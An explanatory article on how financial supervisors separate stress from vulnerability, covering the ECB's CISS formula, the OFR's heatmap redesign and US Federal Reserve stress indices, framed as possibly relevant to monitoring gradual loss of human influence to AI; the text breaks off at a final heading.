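# Financial stress indices and risk dashboards: how supervisors combine them, and what this suggests for monitoring human influence

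## What do financial supervisors watch for, and why do they separate stress from vulnerability?

Systemic risk is the risk that financial trouble spreads widely enough to disrupt services the whole economy needs, such as payments and loans. A single bank can fail without causing this. The trouble becomes systemic when it spreads to other firms, or when many firms try to sell the same assets at once, until households and companies with no part in the original problem can no longer borrow. Macroprudential policy aims to keep the financial system as a whole safe, rather than single firms. A common example is the countercyclical capital buffer. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before lenders and depositors suffer any. Authorities make banks hold extra capital in good times and let them draw on it in bad ones.

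Since the financial crisis of 2007–09, central banks and other public bodies have tracked systemic risk with composite indices and risk dashboards. A composite index combines several indicators into a single number using a fixed rule. One example is the European Central Bank's Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS), which ranges from 0 to 1. A risk dashboard shows many indicators side by side without reducing them to one overall number. A heatmap is a dashboard that colours each indicator by how high it is, usually relative to its own history.

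Some indicators measure stress, which is trouble happening now, and others measure vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that could make future trouble worse. Supervisors mostly try to keep these apart, often with an index for stress and a dashboard for vulnerabilities. What each instrument is good for, and whether the same division would work outside finance, are practical questions because AI is taking over more tasks. A loss of human influence, also called gradual disempowerment, would be a decline in people's ability to steer the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation. Like debt, it could build up slowly, with no visible sign of trouble for long stretches. That resemblance makes the financial experience worth studying, though it does not show that the same methods would work.

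### Who watches, and what they missed before 2008

The European Central Bank (ECB) runs monetary policy for the euro area and also reviews its financial stability. The November edition of its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), for example, points to the growing debt of AI companies and to circular financing, in which suppliers fund the customers who buy from them, making real demand hard to gauge. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) covers the whole European Union and looks beyond banks to investment funds, insurers and market infrastructure. Its annual report for the year to March 2026 describes its mandate as identifying and mitigating systemic risks. It does much of this work through assessments, opinions and recommendations to other authorities.

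The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, monitors the financial system and supervises banks. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), a much smaller body inside the Treasury, gathers data and does research, mainly for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the federal financial regulators meet.

According to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?*, Congress created the OFR in 2010 because senior policymakers had discovered during the crisis that they lacked data on the financial system outside traditional, highly regulated banks. They also knew too little about short-term funding markets, where financial firms borrow for days or weeks at a time. One of these is the repo market, in which a firm borrows cash overnight or for a short period by pledging securities as collateral. The OFR did not begin collecting data on centrally cleared repo trades until 2019, or on trades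 settled directly between two parties until 2022. Brookings cites estimates of about $12 trillion for the gross size of the whole repo market, including $4.6 trillion in trades that are not centrally cleared.

Supervisors' capacity to monitor can also shrink again. The US Office of Financial Research (OFR) plans for 72 staff in fiscal year 2026, down from 196 the year before, according to one of its budget documents. Government Executive (2026) reported in March that departures had already reduced the office's data team to a few people.

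### What counts as stress, and what as vulnerability

The law that set up the US arrangements never defined "financial stability", as the FSOC (the Oversight Council) notes in its 2025 annual report, so the agencies have had to supply their own definitions. The clearest come from OFR staff. In *The OFR Financial System Vulnerabilities Monitor*, McLaughlin, Minson and colleagues (2018) call a financial system stable if it can keep performing its basic functions under stress. Stress is a current disruption of the system, which can be as small as brief nervousness among stock investors. A vulnerability is a weakness, such as high debt or unstable funding, that could start, amplify or spread a future disruption.

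Their example is Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008. Lehman and other broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves) relied on funding that lenders could withdraw within days, while their assets would take much longer to sell at a decent price. This reliance on unstable funding was the vulnerability, and it existed even while lenders kept renewing their loans and nothing was disrupted. The stress began with the run in 2008, when lenders lost confidence and withdrew their funding. A firm in that position has to sell assets quickly and cheaply, which lowers the value of the same assets held by other firms.

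The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) distinguishes vulnerabilities from shocks, which are adverse events such as a war or a jump in the oil price. A shock may cause little stress in a sturdy system, but it can do great damage where debts are high and funding is unstable. The Federal Reserve argues that shocks are hard to predict, whereas vulnerabilities build up and recede over time and so are suited to monitoring. It therefore concentrates on four vulnerabilities: asset prices that are high relative to fundamentals, heavy borrowing by businesses and households, high leverage (assets relative to a firm's own capital) in the financial sector, and funding that investors could withdraw quickly.

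This is a sensible way to focus attention, but the Federal Reserve acknowledges that a framework built on measurable weaknesses does not capture risks that are new or hard to quantify.

### Why calm markets can hide growing risk

Supervisors separate stress from vulnerability because the two often move in opposite directions, so one measure can't replace the other. They diverge partly because of how banks control their own risk.

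Many banks limit their risk using Value-at-Risk, an estimate of the loss they would exceed only with some small probability. Suppose a bank requires that the loss it expects to exceed on one day in a hundred be no larger than its capital. In turbulent markets it might estimate that loss at 5 per cent of its assets, which lets it hold assets worth 20 times its capital. After a calm year the estimate might drop to 2.5 per cent, which lets it hold 40 times its capital. If it does, it has broken no limit and its risk report looks the same, but a 2.5 per cent fall in prices would now wipe out all of its capital instead of half.

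What is prudent for one bank can therefore be dangerous when all banks do it. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (2009) tested this in a simulated market of leveraged funds and the banks that lend to them. When banks lowered the permitted leverage after volatile periods and raised it after quiet ones, there were more defaults and more volatility than under a fixed limit, even though the variable limit was never higher than the fixed one. The harm came from the funds all having to reduce their leverage at the same time.

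The idea predates the models. *Inside Money, Procyclical Leverage, and Banking Catastrophes* (2014) quotes Andrew Crockett, who headed the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks), as suggesting in 2000 that risk increases during upswings and materialises in recessions. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov coined the name "volatility paradox", which already appears in their February 2011 draft of *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*. The draft states that with low outside risk "experts assume higher leverage making the system more prone to systemic volatility spikes".

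"Experts" in that model stand for banks and entrepreneurs. They use capital goods more productively than ordinary households can, and they borrow from households to buy them. The value of what they hold fluctuates for two reasons:

- News about future productivity moves it by an amount σ. This is exogenous risk, which comes from outside the financial system.
- The market price of capital goods also moves, by an amount that we can call s, because the experts themselves buy and sell. This is endogenous risk, which the system generates on its own.

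Total volatility is σ + s. If an expert finances herself with debt and holds assets worth x times her net worth, the volatility of her net worth is x(σ + s).

A fall in σ, the outside risk, makes any crisis that follows more severe. Assets look safer, so experts choose a higher x. In normal times this does little harm, because an expert who takes a moderate loss can rebuild her capital by paying out less in dividends and bonuses. After a large loss, cutting payouts is not enough and she has to sell assets. Her sales lower the price, which reduces the net worth of every other expert who holds the same assets. They sell as well, and s jumps.

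The published 2014 version, Brunnermeier and Sannikov's *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, shifts the emphasis slightly. Its abstract uses "volatility paradox" for the finding that endogenous risk persists in a crisis even when exogenous risk is very low. The introduction keeps the leverage mechanism and adds that low-risk environments favour the build-up of systemic risk. Both wordings concern σ, which nobody observes directly. Supervisors see market volatility, which mixes σ with s, so they need evidence beyond the theorem to treat quiet markets as a warning sign.

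In the years around 2007, leverage and share prices moved as a near mirror image of volatility, according to *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2015), which offers the episode only as an anecdotal illustration. *Learning from history* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) provides a much broader test, using data for 60 countries that go back as far as 211 years. It found that prolonged periods of low volatility predicted banking crises, through excessive credit and leverage, but that the level of volatility itself did not.

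Stress and vulnerability have diverged again recently, so far without a crisis. During 2025 hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds that often borrow heavily) increased their positions in US government debt and related derivatives by $1 trillion, to about $4.1 trillion. In the OFR's *Calm Markets and Underlying Risks* (2026), staff described volatility over the same period as "noticeably tame". In Europe the ESRB found that the stock-market volatility implied by option prices stayed fairly low for most of the year to March 2026, apart from a spike over US tariffs in April 2025 and a rise in early 2026. It still gave the risk of a disorderly market correction its highest rating, "severe". The Chinese financial news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), citing the Federal Reserve's latest review, reported in *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026) that US government bond yields and their volatility had risen by November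 2026. Yet share prices remained high relative to earnings, and the extra yield on corporate bonds was still below its long-run median. A thin extra yield can mean that companies are sound or that investors have stopped asking to be paid for risk, and market prices alone cannot show which.

Stress and vulnerability call for opposite policy responses. When vulnerability is high and markets are calm, the authorities have time to make banks build up capital. The same demand during a crisis would force banks to cut lending and sell assets, which would make the crisis worse. Brunnermeier and Sannikov conclude from their model that rules should push institutions to retain earnings in good times and should loosen in downturns. A supervisor who used a measure of stress to time the countercyclical buffer would tend to raise it exactly when banks needed to use it.

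### How the OFR came to split its monitor

The OFR ran into the problem with its own heatmap, the Financial Stability Monitor, which it developed in 2013 and published twice a year. The heatmap had 62 indicators in five groups: macroeconomic, market, credit, funding and liquidity, and contagion. In July 2017, OFR staff presented a plan to overhaul it to the Financial Research Advisory Committee, a panel of outside advisers. They explained in a discussion paper (OFR, 2017) that the heatmap combined measures of vulnerability and stress, "which tend to co-move negatively". They proposed to use the heatmap only for vulnerability and to leave stress to the office's existing Financial Stress Index.

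An invented example shows why the mixture was a problem. Suppose a group has two indicators, each scored from 1 (low risk) to 6 (high risk). One measures how expensive assets are and the other how turbulent markets are. In a boom they might be 6 and 1, and in a crash 1 and 6. The average is 3.5 both times, so a reader who sees only the average can't tell the boom from the crash.

Stress and vulnerability did not fully cancel out in the real monitor, because it reflected stress more. OFR slides for the same meeting (2017) attribute this to the statistical tests that helped select and weight the indicators. Those tests favoured coincident indicators, which move with a crisis, over those that move before one.

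The staff recalculated the scores back to 2000 and set them beside the old ones. For two of the groups, the four quarters of each year around the crisis looked like this:

| Risk group and version | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, old | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3, 4, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 5 |
| Market, proposed | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Funding and liquidity, old | 2, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
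| Funding and liquidity, proposed | 5, 6, 6, 5 | 4, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |

The dates of the old market scores could be off by a quarter, because the OFR lists 68 quarters from 2000 to 2016 but only 67 scores. If the last quarter of 2016 is missing, the peak of 5 falls at the end of 2008, just after Lehman's failure, as one would expect. If the first quarter of 2000 is missing, every score moves a quarter later and the peak falls in early 2009. The contrast with the proposed scores holds in both cases.

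On the old market score, 2006 was a middling year and the end of 2008 was the most dangerous point in the whole series. The proposed score was at its maximum throughout 2006, when assets were expensive and investors confident, and at its minimum of 1 by the end of 2008, in the middle of the worst crisis in decades. It treats overpriced assets as a weakness because their prices can fall, and by the end of 2008 prices had already collapsed.

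Separating stress from vulnerability accounts for only part of the change, because the staff also replaced the scoring method. Extreme values had skewed the old scores, and no group ever reached a 6. The proposed method ranks each observation against its history and assigns all six scores about equally often. The new scale therefore probably explains some of the move from 4 to 6 in 2006, but it could hardly have turned the rise of 2008 into a fall. That reversal reflects which indicators the staff chose and which direction they treated as dangerous.

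The heatmap's proposed market group still included the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for US shares, under the label of risk appetite. The group's score dropped to 1 in late 2008, when the VIX was extremely high, so the staff almost certainly counted low volatility as the danger. The same series can therefore indicate stress when it is high and vulnerability when it is low, so stress indices and vulnerability monitors differ in how supervisors read the data as well as in which data they use.

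Funding and liquidity behaved differently. On the proposed scores, this group was already at 5 or 6 in 2006 and stayed at 6 throughout 2008. Credit did much the same. So the claim that stress and vulnerability move in opposite directions holds best for market prices, which adjust within days. Debts and funding structures take years to unwind and can stay weak during a crisis. The funding group also retained some measures that closely resemble stress measures, such as the gap between banks' borrowing costs and Treasury bill yields. McLaughlin and colleagues concede that key measures of funding risk, trading liquidity and contagion between institutions gave no signal until stress had arrived, when little or no time was left to act. They kept these measures because the weaknesses were real and nothing better was available.

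The new heatmap went live later in 2017 as the Financial System Vulnerabilities Monitor, with 58 indicators, ten fewer than the July slides had proposed. In it, McLaughlin and colleagues found elevated scores for property valuations, mortgage credit, bank capital and bank liquidity for the period three to five years before the crisis. They acknowledged that the staff had preferred methods that gave timely warning of past instability, and that the monitor ranks each past quarter against all the data available today. Because that includes data from later quarters, supervisors in 2006 would not have seen the same scores.

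## How does the ECB's CISS turn fifteen market signals into one number?

The ECB's CISS (pronounced "kiss") measures only stress. It includes no data on debt levels or bank capital, the kind of weakness the OFR's heatmap tracks. It also largely avoids the hindsight in the heatmap's scores, because it ranks each new day's data only against data available by that day.

The index should rise most when trouble is both severe and widespread. *CISS of death* (Chavleishvili and Kremer, 2025) defines systemic stress as a state in which indicators from several markets are extremely high at the same time and strongly interdependent. A panic confined to one market does not meet this definition, however severe it is. The daily version of the index replaces each indicator with its historical rank and measures how closely each pair of ranks has recently moved together. It then multiplies the two ranks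 in each pair by that measure and averages the results over all pairs. The list of indicators and the settings used below come from *Measuring Systemic Financial Stress and its Risks for Growth* (Chavleishvili and Kremer, 2021), an earlier draft of the article with the same design.

### The fifteen indicators

The euro area version uses these inputs:

| Market segment | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Money market | Volatility of the three-month Euribor rate; gap between Euribor and the French Treasury bill rate |
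| Bond market | Volatility of German ten-year government bonds; gap between ten-year swap rates and German government yields; gaps between A-rated company bonds and AAA-rated government bonds, one for financial and one for non-financial companies |
| Shares of non-financial companies | Volatility; loss from the two-year peak; book-to-price ratio |
| Shares of financial companies | The same three measures |
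| Foreign exchange | Volatility of the euro against the dollar, the yen and the pound |

Seven of the fifteen signals are volatilities. Each is a moving average of squared daily changes, weighted toward recent days, so it rises after large moves in either direction.

The gaps mostly compare what riskier borrowers pay with what safe governments pay. Euribor is the rate at which euro area banks lend to one another without collateral. Its gap over Treasury bills widens when banks doubt each other's ability to repay or want to keep their cash. A swap rate is the fixed rate one party pays in exchange for variable interest payments. Its gap over German yields widens when investors pay extra for the safest and most easily sold bonds, which pushes those yields down.

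The loss from the peak is how far the share index has fallen from its highest value over the past two years, as a fraction of that value. An index that stands at 70 after a peak of 100 scores 0.30. The book-to-price ratio divides the accounting value of companies by their market value, so it rises when share prices fall. The CISS treats cheap shares as a sign of stress because it measures a fall that has already happened, whereas the OFR's new heatmap treats expensive assets as the danger.

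Chavleishvili and Kremer included only indicators that cover a broad market or a benchmark asset, have a long history and appear daily with a delay of at most one business day. These criteria leave fairly standard market data and exclude markets without a long daily record, such as repo trades settled directly between two parties.

Market prices also reflect official interventions. If a central bank calms the bond market by promising to buy bonds, the index falls whether or not the underlying problem has gone away. Chavleishvili and Kremer acknowledge that one could argue stress indices can only measure the stress that remains after such interventions.

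### Why the index uses ranks

The fifteen indicators have different units, and some produce extreme values far more often than others. The CISS puts them on one scale with a rank transform, which replaces each reading with the share of readings so far that were at or below it:

zᵢ = (days up to today on which indicator i was at or below today's reading) ÷ (all days up to today)

If an indicator has 6,000 daily readings and today's is at least as high as 5,700 of them, its rank is 0.95, and a new record high always gets 1.

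Most stress indices use standard scores instead, which measure how many standard deviations a reading lies from the mean. A crisis changes both the mean and the standard deviation, which can sharply change the scores of earlier readings. Suppose an interest-rate gap has averaged 0.3 percentage points over 1,000 days, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A reading of 0.6 has a standard score of 3. If 990 of the readings were at or below 0.6, its rank is 0.99. A crisis then adds 250 days on which the gap averages 2 points and never drops as low as 0.6. Over all 1,250 days the mean is 0.64, so the old reading's standard score falls from 3 to just below zero. Its rank falls less, from 0.99 to 0.79.

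Chavleishvili and Kremer show the same effect with real data. They took the Ted spread, the gap between the three-month interbank rate for dollars and the US Treasury bill rate, and limited the series to 2002–2011. Standard scores calculated day by day showed several peaks before the global financial crisis. Most of these peaks almost disappeared when the scores were recalculated with the mean and standard deviation of the whole decade, while the ranks changed much less. The sample is deliberately short, which makes the problem look worse than it would in a series covering several crises.

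The expanding sample, rather than the use of ranks, prevents look-ahead bias, the error of judging a past signal with data that did not exist at the time. Each day's rank uses only the data up to that day, and nobody revises it afterwards. One could calculate standard scores in the same way, but a given score would mean something quite different before and after a crisis. The meaning of a given rank also shifts, but less.

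Adding later data changed the original weekly index only slightly. Holló, Kremer and Lo Duca (2012), in *CISS*, calculated it once with expanding samples and once with the full sample up to 2011. The two versions differed by 0.015 on average and by 0.076 at most, in February 2008.

In the daily index, the protection begins only in January 2002, because some euro area series start in 1999 or shortly before and the ranking needs a few years of data first. For earlier days, the calculation ranks each reading against the whole period up to the end of 2001. The index's values for the 1987 stock market crash and the peak of the dot-com boom therefore contain some hindsight.

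Ranks also discard information, as Kremer concedes in his doctoral thesis, *Financial Instability and the Macroeconomy* (2016). They keep the order of the readings but lose the distances between them. If an interest-rate gap sets a record at 1 percentage point and climbs to 3 points over the following week, its rank stays at 1 the whole time. This may matter in practice. Illing and Liu, whose 2006 index for Canada started this line of research, compared ranks with standard scores. Chavleishvili and Kremer report in a footnote that the indices built from standard scores matched known crisis events better.

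### How the index measures whether markets agree

High ranks in several markets on the same day could be a coincidence. The CISS therefore tracks how closely the ranks of each pair of indicators have agreed of late. It subtracts 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, from both ranks and multiplies the results. The product is positive if both indicators are above the midpoint or both below it, and negative if they are on opposite sides. A running average takes in the new product every day:

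hᵢⱼ today = 0.85 × hᵢⱼ yesterday + 0.15 × (zᵢ − 0.5) × (zⱼ − 0.5)

Dividing hᵢⱼ by the square root of hᵢᵢ × hⱼⱼ gives the rank correlation ρᵢⱼ, which lies between −1 and 1.

With a decay factor of 0.85, a day's influence halves in a little over four trading days, and the latest ten trading days carry 80 per cent of the weight. Chavleishvili and Kremer consider this value a workable compromise because the results are smooth enough in normal times but still follow the abrupt shifts of a crisis.

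The CISS correlation, ρ, compares each reading with a fixed midpoint of 0.5, whereas an ordinary correlation compares it with the recent average. Suppose two indicators both stay near 0.9 for weeks, with small, unrelated daily movements. Their ordinary correlation over those weeks would be near zero, but their CISS correlation would be near 1 because both are far above the midpoint. As long as stress levels move slowly, ρ mostly reflects whether two indicators have spent the past couple of weeks on the same side of the midpoint.

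Correlations can also be high when the indicators are all low. On 31 January 2007, with markets still calm, most of the US indicators were in the bottom 30 per cent of their historical ranges, and the correlations between them were mostly between 0.8 and 1. On 10 October 2008, weeks after Lehman's failure, the correlations were again very high, but nearly all the indicators were at or just below their record levels. Correlation alone doesn't distinguish these two days, so the index multiplies it by the indicators' ranks.

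### The formula and its likeness to portfolio risk

With N = 15 indicators, the index is

CISS = (1/N²) × the sum over all i and j of zᵢ × zⱼ × ρᵢⱼ

The sum has 225 terms. Fifteen pair an indicator with itself, where the correlation is 1. The other 210 count each of the 105 distinct pairs twice. The index is close to 0 when every rank is close to 0, and it reaches 1 only if all fifteen indicators are at record highs and perfectly correlated.

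The formula comes from the theory of investment portfolios, and Kremer credits Holló with the idea of using it here. If an investor divides her money equally among N assets, the variance of her return is

(1/N²) × the sum over all i and j of σᵢ × σⱼ × ρᵢⱼ

where σ is the standard deviation of each asset's return. The CISS puts stress ranks in place of the standard deviations. Ten volatile shares make a fairly safe portfolio if their prices move independently, because gains on some offset losses on others. If they all fall together, spreading the money has achieved little. A financial system has something like this protection too. A company that can't sell bonds may still get a bank loan, provided the banks are not in trouble at the same time. Holló and colleagues chose their five segments broadly enough that, if all of them failed together, the economy would presumably have no major source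 of finance left.

The comparison with portfolio theory is only an analogy. The CISS uses ranks where portfolio theory uses standard deviations, and nothing in the theory shows that economic damage grows in line with this particular sum. Holló and colleagues themselves call the index far from ideal, since no structural model of systemic risk determines its indicators, their transformation or their weights.

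Chavleishvili and Kremer also calculated an actual variance of this sort for the US financial system, from nine series of daily changes in prices and interest rates. It spiked in the same well-known crises as the CISS but subsided sooner. They attribute the difference to CISS inputs such as interest-rate gaps, which stay wide for longer than volatility stays high.

### A three-market example

The table uses three invented markets to show how correlations affect the CISS. It compares the CISS with the square of the plain average of the ranks, the value the formula would give if every correlation were 1.

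| Ranks | Correlations | Squared average | CISS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | all 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.756 | 0.054 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | all 0.1 | 0.810 | 0.324 | 0.486 |
| 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | all 0.1 | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.080 |

In the top row, the three self-pairs contribute 0.81 each and the six other terms 0.81 × 0.9 each. These sum to 6.804, which divided by 9 gives 0.756. In the middle row, the six other terms shrink to 0.081 each, and the index falls by more than half although no market has become calmer. In the bottom row, only one market is in trouble. Most of the drop from the top row comes from the other two markets' lower ranks, which reduce the squared average to 0.188 even before accounting for correlations.

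Chavleishvili and Kremer call the difference in the last column the correlation discount. It equals (1/N²) times the sum of zᵢ × zⱼ × (1 − ρᵢⱼ), so it is zero when all markets move together.

An example with three markets understates the effect of correlation, because a third of the terms pair a market with itself. With fifteen indicators, only a fifteenth do. If all fifteen indicators stood at 0.9, the index would be 0.73 with correlations of 0.9 and 0.13 with correlations of 0.1.

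The conditions in the middle row could not last long. If three unrelated markets all jumped to 0.9 and stayed there, the daily updating would raise their correlations from zero to about 0.9 in roughly two weeks. Part of the index's response to a sudden, general shock therefore arrives some days late. In the bottom row, if one market stayed at 0.9 and the others at 0.2, its correlation with each of them would approach −1, the correlations among the others would approach 1, and the index would fall to about 0.03.

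When some correlations are negative, a rise in one market's stress can in principle lower the CISS. Suppose the two calm markets rose from 0.2 to 0.4 and stayed there. They would still be below the midpoint, so the correlations would keep their signs, and the index would drop to almost zero even though stress had increased. The effect should be much weaker in the published index, because real data are noisier and there are fifteen series, but it still makes small movements at low levels a poor guide to small changes in stress. At high levels the problem largely disappears, because indicators that have all stayed above the midpoint for a while have positive correlations.

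Squaring also affects how the index looks. The ranks in the bottom row average 0.43, which becomes 0.19 when squared. Kremer gives an alternative formula that takes the square root of the whole expression, like converting a variance to a standard deviation. The three rows would then read 0.87, 0.57 and 0.33. The order is the same, but the contrast between crisis and calm is smaller, so the CISS looks quiet in normal times partly because of the squaring.

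The main real example is the dot-com boom and bust. Technology shares soared in the late 1990s, but by October 2002 the Nasdaq, a US share index with many technology companies, had fallen about 75 per cent from its peak. When Chavleishvili and Kremer split the US stress index into its parts, the correlation discount was large in those years and close to zero during the global financial crisis. They call the dot-com years a prime example of a largely non-systemic episode, in which stress was high in some markets but not widespread.

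It is less clear that this confirms the design. Holló and colleagues had used the same episode to illustrate stress that builds up gradually without a single triggering event, and suggested that lists of famous crises are likely to miss such "hidden periods of systemic stress". The two papers share an author and a method, yet they classify the episode differently. The discount shows that stress was uneven across markets in those years, but the formula cannot establish whether that made it harmless to the wider economy.

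### The 2012 version and the question of weights

The ECB still publishes the original CISS alongside the "New CISS". Its *Composite indicator of systemic stress (CISS)* data page lists weekly values for the original and daily values for the new version. Both combine fifteen euro area indicators using the same general idea, but the original does so in two stages.

Holló and colleagues sorted the indicators into five segments of three and took a plain average of the ranks within each segment. They then combined the five resulting subindices with the portfolio formula, so the older index has only ten distinct correlations, compared with 105 in the daily one. A plain average treats the three indicators in a segment as if they were perfectly correlated, which contradicts the idea behind the index. The designers acknowledged this inconsistency but accepted it because correlation weights at both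 stages would have smoothed the index too much, and because some countries have only one or two usable indicators for a segment.

The older index also gives weight to past observations for much longer. Its decay factor of 0.93 is close to 0.85 but applies per week instead of per day, so an observation's weight takes almost ten weeks to halve. When Holló and colleagues tried other values, 0.89 made the spikes sharper and 0.97 made them flatter, but the same episodes stood out.

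The most contested difference is in the weights. Holló and colleagues wanted each segment to count in proportion to the harm that stress there does to the economy, which they measured by industrial production. They estimated this harm in two ways:

- Four vector autoregressions, models in which each variable depends on the recent past of all of them, traced what happened to production over the 24 months after a jump in each subindex. A segment's weight was its share of the combined effect.
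- Quantile regressions estimated the link between stress and production when production was doing badly, from the 5th to the 30th percentile of outcomes. An average over all outcomes would have diluted the effect of rare crises. This approach produced another four sets of weights.

The final weights are the average of all eight sets. The daily version drops this procedure and gives each indicator the same weight, partly because, as Chavleishvili and Kremer put it, the earlier weights were "often perceived as arbitrary". Adding up the indicators in each segment shows what the change meant:

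| Segment | 2012 index, euro area | Daily index, euro area | Daily index, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money market | 19% | 13% | 20% |
| Bond market | 22% | 27% | 20% |
| Non-financial shares | 14% | 20% | 20% |
| Financial companies | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Foreign exchange | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The segments do not match exactly because a measure of financial companies' borrowing costs moved from the segment for those companies to the one for the bond market.

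Equal weights spare the designers from choosing among models of industrial production. They also remove a remaining source of hindsight. The older index ranked its data in real time but applied one set of weights, estimated with data from the crisis itself, to every year. Finally, equal weights avoid circularity, since an index tuned to industrial production is weak evidence that financial stress harms industrial production.

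The choice of fixed weights probably had little effect on the index. Holló and colleagues had found that changing the weights made only minor differences. Chavleishvili and Kremer built an index from the first principal component of the fifteen US indicators, which is the weighted sum that captures as much of their joint movement as possible. It was almost identical to an index that simply averaged them, which suggests that no indicator should get much more weight than the others. The time-varying correlations, by contrast, made a visible difference.

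Because each indicator has equal weight, choosing which indicators to include also determines how much each market counts. The euro area's money market makes up 13 per cent of the daily index only because it has two indicators where the US has three. Adding a fourth exchange rate would raise the share of foreign exchange from 20 to 25 per cent, even if it moved almost exactly like the other three. Volatility accounts for nearly half the index because every segment has at least one volatility measure and foreign exchange has only volatility measures. Kremer describes the selection of indicators as "a greatly arbitrary choice", which he narrows with rules about coverage, speed and length of history. Those rules favour markets that already produce good daily prices. The comparison with the first principal component covered only indicators that had passed them, so it could not have revealed that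 an important market was missing.

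## How do the US stress indices work, and why do their past readings change?

The daily CISS gives all fifteen indicators equal weight, whereas US stress indices mostly use weights estimated statistically from the data. Several regional Federal Reserve banks publish such indices, and their staff repeat the estimation whenever new data arrive. An index's reading for 1996 can therefore change in 2019, even though no price from 1996 has changed.

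### How the first principal component works

The St. Louis Fed has published a weekly index since 2010. It combines 18 series: seven interest rates, six spreads (gaps between two interest rates) and five others, such as the VIX. The St. Louis Fed (2010) set out the calculation in an appendix to its *National Economic Trends*:

1. Convert each series to standard scores, so that all 18 have the same unit.
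2. Find the first principal component, the weighted sum that best captures their joint movement.
3. Scale the weights so that the index has a standard deviation of 1.

The VIX had a weight of 0.110 in the first version, so a rise of one standard deviation in the VIX added 0.11 to the index.

A series gets a large weight if it tends to move with the others. In an invented example with three series, the first two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and 0.2 with the third. The third series then gets a weight of 0.30, against 0.67 for each of the others, and the component accounts for 63 per cent of the total variation. If a crisis then hits all three markets and raises every correlation over the whole sample to 0.8, the three weights become equal, and the new weights apply to every past week as well.

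The St. Louis Fed assumed that financial stress is the main reason its 18 series move together. The procedure can't confirm this, because it picks out the largest shared movement, whatever the cause. In the first version of the index, that movement accounted for only 44.3 per cent of the variation in the series.

A reading of zero on this index means average stress over the sample, which starts in late 1993. *The St. Louis Fed's Financial Stress Index, Version 2.0*, a post on the blog of the bank's public economic database, FRED, explains that values above zero indicate more stress than average and values below zero indicate less.

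Unlike in the CISS, correlations here are averages over decades and affect only the weights, so on any given day the index is just a weighted sum. With three equally weighted series, readings of 6, 0 and 0 give the same result as 2, 2 and 2, though the first is a panic in one market and the second is trouble in all three. The CISS would soon be much higher in the second case, because its correlations mostly cover the last two weeks. Standard scores can also be negative, so a very calm market can cancel out a stressed one.

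### Four indices and their differences

| Index | Inputs | Published | Source of the weights | Past readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Fed | 18 | Weekly | Principal component, data since 1993 | Recalculated |
| Kansas City Fed | 11 | Monthly | Principal component, data since 1990 | Recalculated |
| Chicago Fed | 105 | Weekly | Dynamic factor model, data since 1971 | Recalculated |
| OFR | 33 | Daily | Factor model, data up to the day in question | Normally left alone |

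The Kansas City index is the most similar to the St. Louis one. It has seven yield spreads and four measures of how asset prices behave, such as the VIX and the volatility of bank shares, but no plain interest rates. Each release shows the latest values next to the ones published a month earlier, so readers can see that the numbers are provisional. In the Kansas City Fed's *The KCFSI suggests financial stress increased in May* (2022), for example, the reading for March 2022 had changed slightly, from −0.05 to −0.07.

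The Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI) is meant to show how easily the economy can obtain finance, as well as whether markets are in trouble. The *National Financial Conditions Index (NFCI)* page lists 105 inputs, grouped into risk, credit and leverage. Falling leverage generally goes with a higher reading, which means tighter conditions. A lending boom therefore tends to make conditions look loose, even though the Federal Reserve treats heavy borrowing as a vulnerability.

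Many of the Chicago inputs are monthly or quarterly and arrive late. The missing figures are estimated with a dynamic factor model, which assumes that one hidden factor drives all the series and that its value this week depends on its values in earlier weeks. The model predicts the missing figures from that pattern and whatever data have arrived, and the index changes when the real figures come in. The change is usually tiny. The Chicago Fed's *What Can Revisions to the NFCI Tell Us About Stock Market Volatility?* (2020) put the average revision to the previous week's value at 0.017. But past patterns were a poor guide to the missing figures when the pandemic hit the markets and users most wanted an accurate reading. From late February 2020, every weekly revision was between two and six standard deviations away from the usual one.

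The OFR built its index so that this would not happen. As Monin (2019) explains in *The OFR Financial Stress Index*, the calculation standardises each of 33 daily indicators using only data up to that day, estimates a single common factor from the same data, and keeps the factor's value for the latest day as the index. The next day it starts again with one more observation and leaves the earlier results alone. The formula is

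FSI today = the sum over all indicators of wᵢ × Xᵢ

where Xᵢ is the standardised indicator, wᵢ is today's weight, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. On 31 December 2018 the VIX was 0.790 standard deviations above its average and had a weight of 0.254, so it contributed 0.201. The whole index stood at 0.268. Share valuations and credit were more stressed than average that day, while the volatility group as a whole was calmer, at −0.326, in spite of the VIX.

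The indicators cover the United States, other advanced economies and emerging markets. Monin removed most indicators whose correlation with another indicator was above 0.8 in both calm and turbulent periods, which limits double counting.

The OFR and St. Louis indices use different scales. If all 33 indicators in the OFR index had equal weights and each stood one standard deviation above its average, the index would be about 5.7. The first version of the St. Louis index was scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, so a reading of 5.7 on it would be extreme.

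Leaving old values alone also makes readings from different years harder to compare, because each is measured against the history available at the time. A zero in 2018 means average stress over a history that includes the global financial crisis, which had not yet happened in 2006. This changing baseline may be why the index averaged 0.76, not zero, between January 2000 and August 2017. An index of this kind shows what an official could have seen in 2006, but a recalculated index is better for comparing 2006 with 2018 on one scale.

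### Why the definition of normal moves

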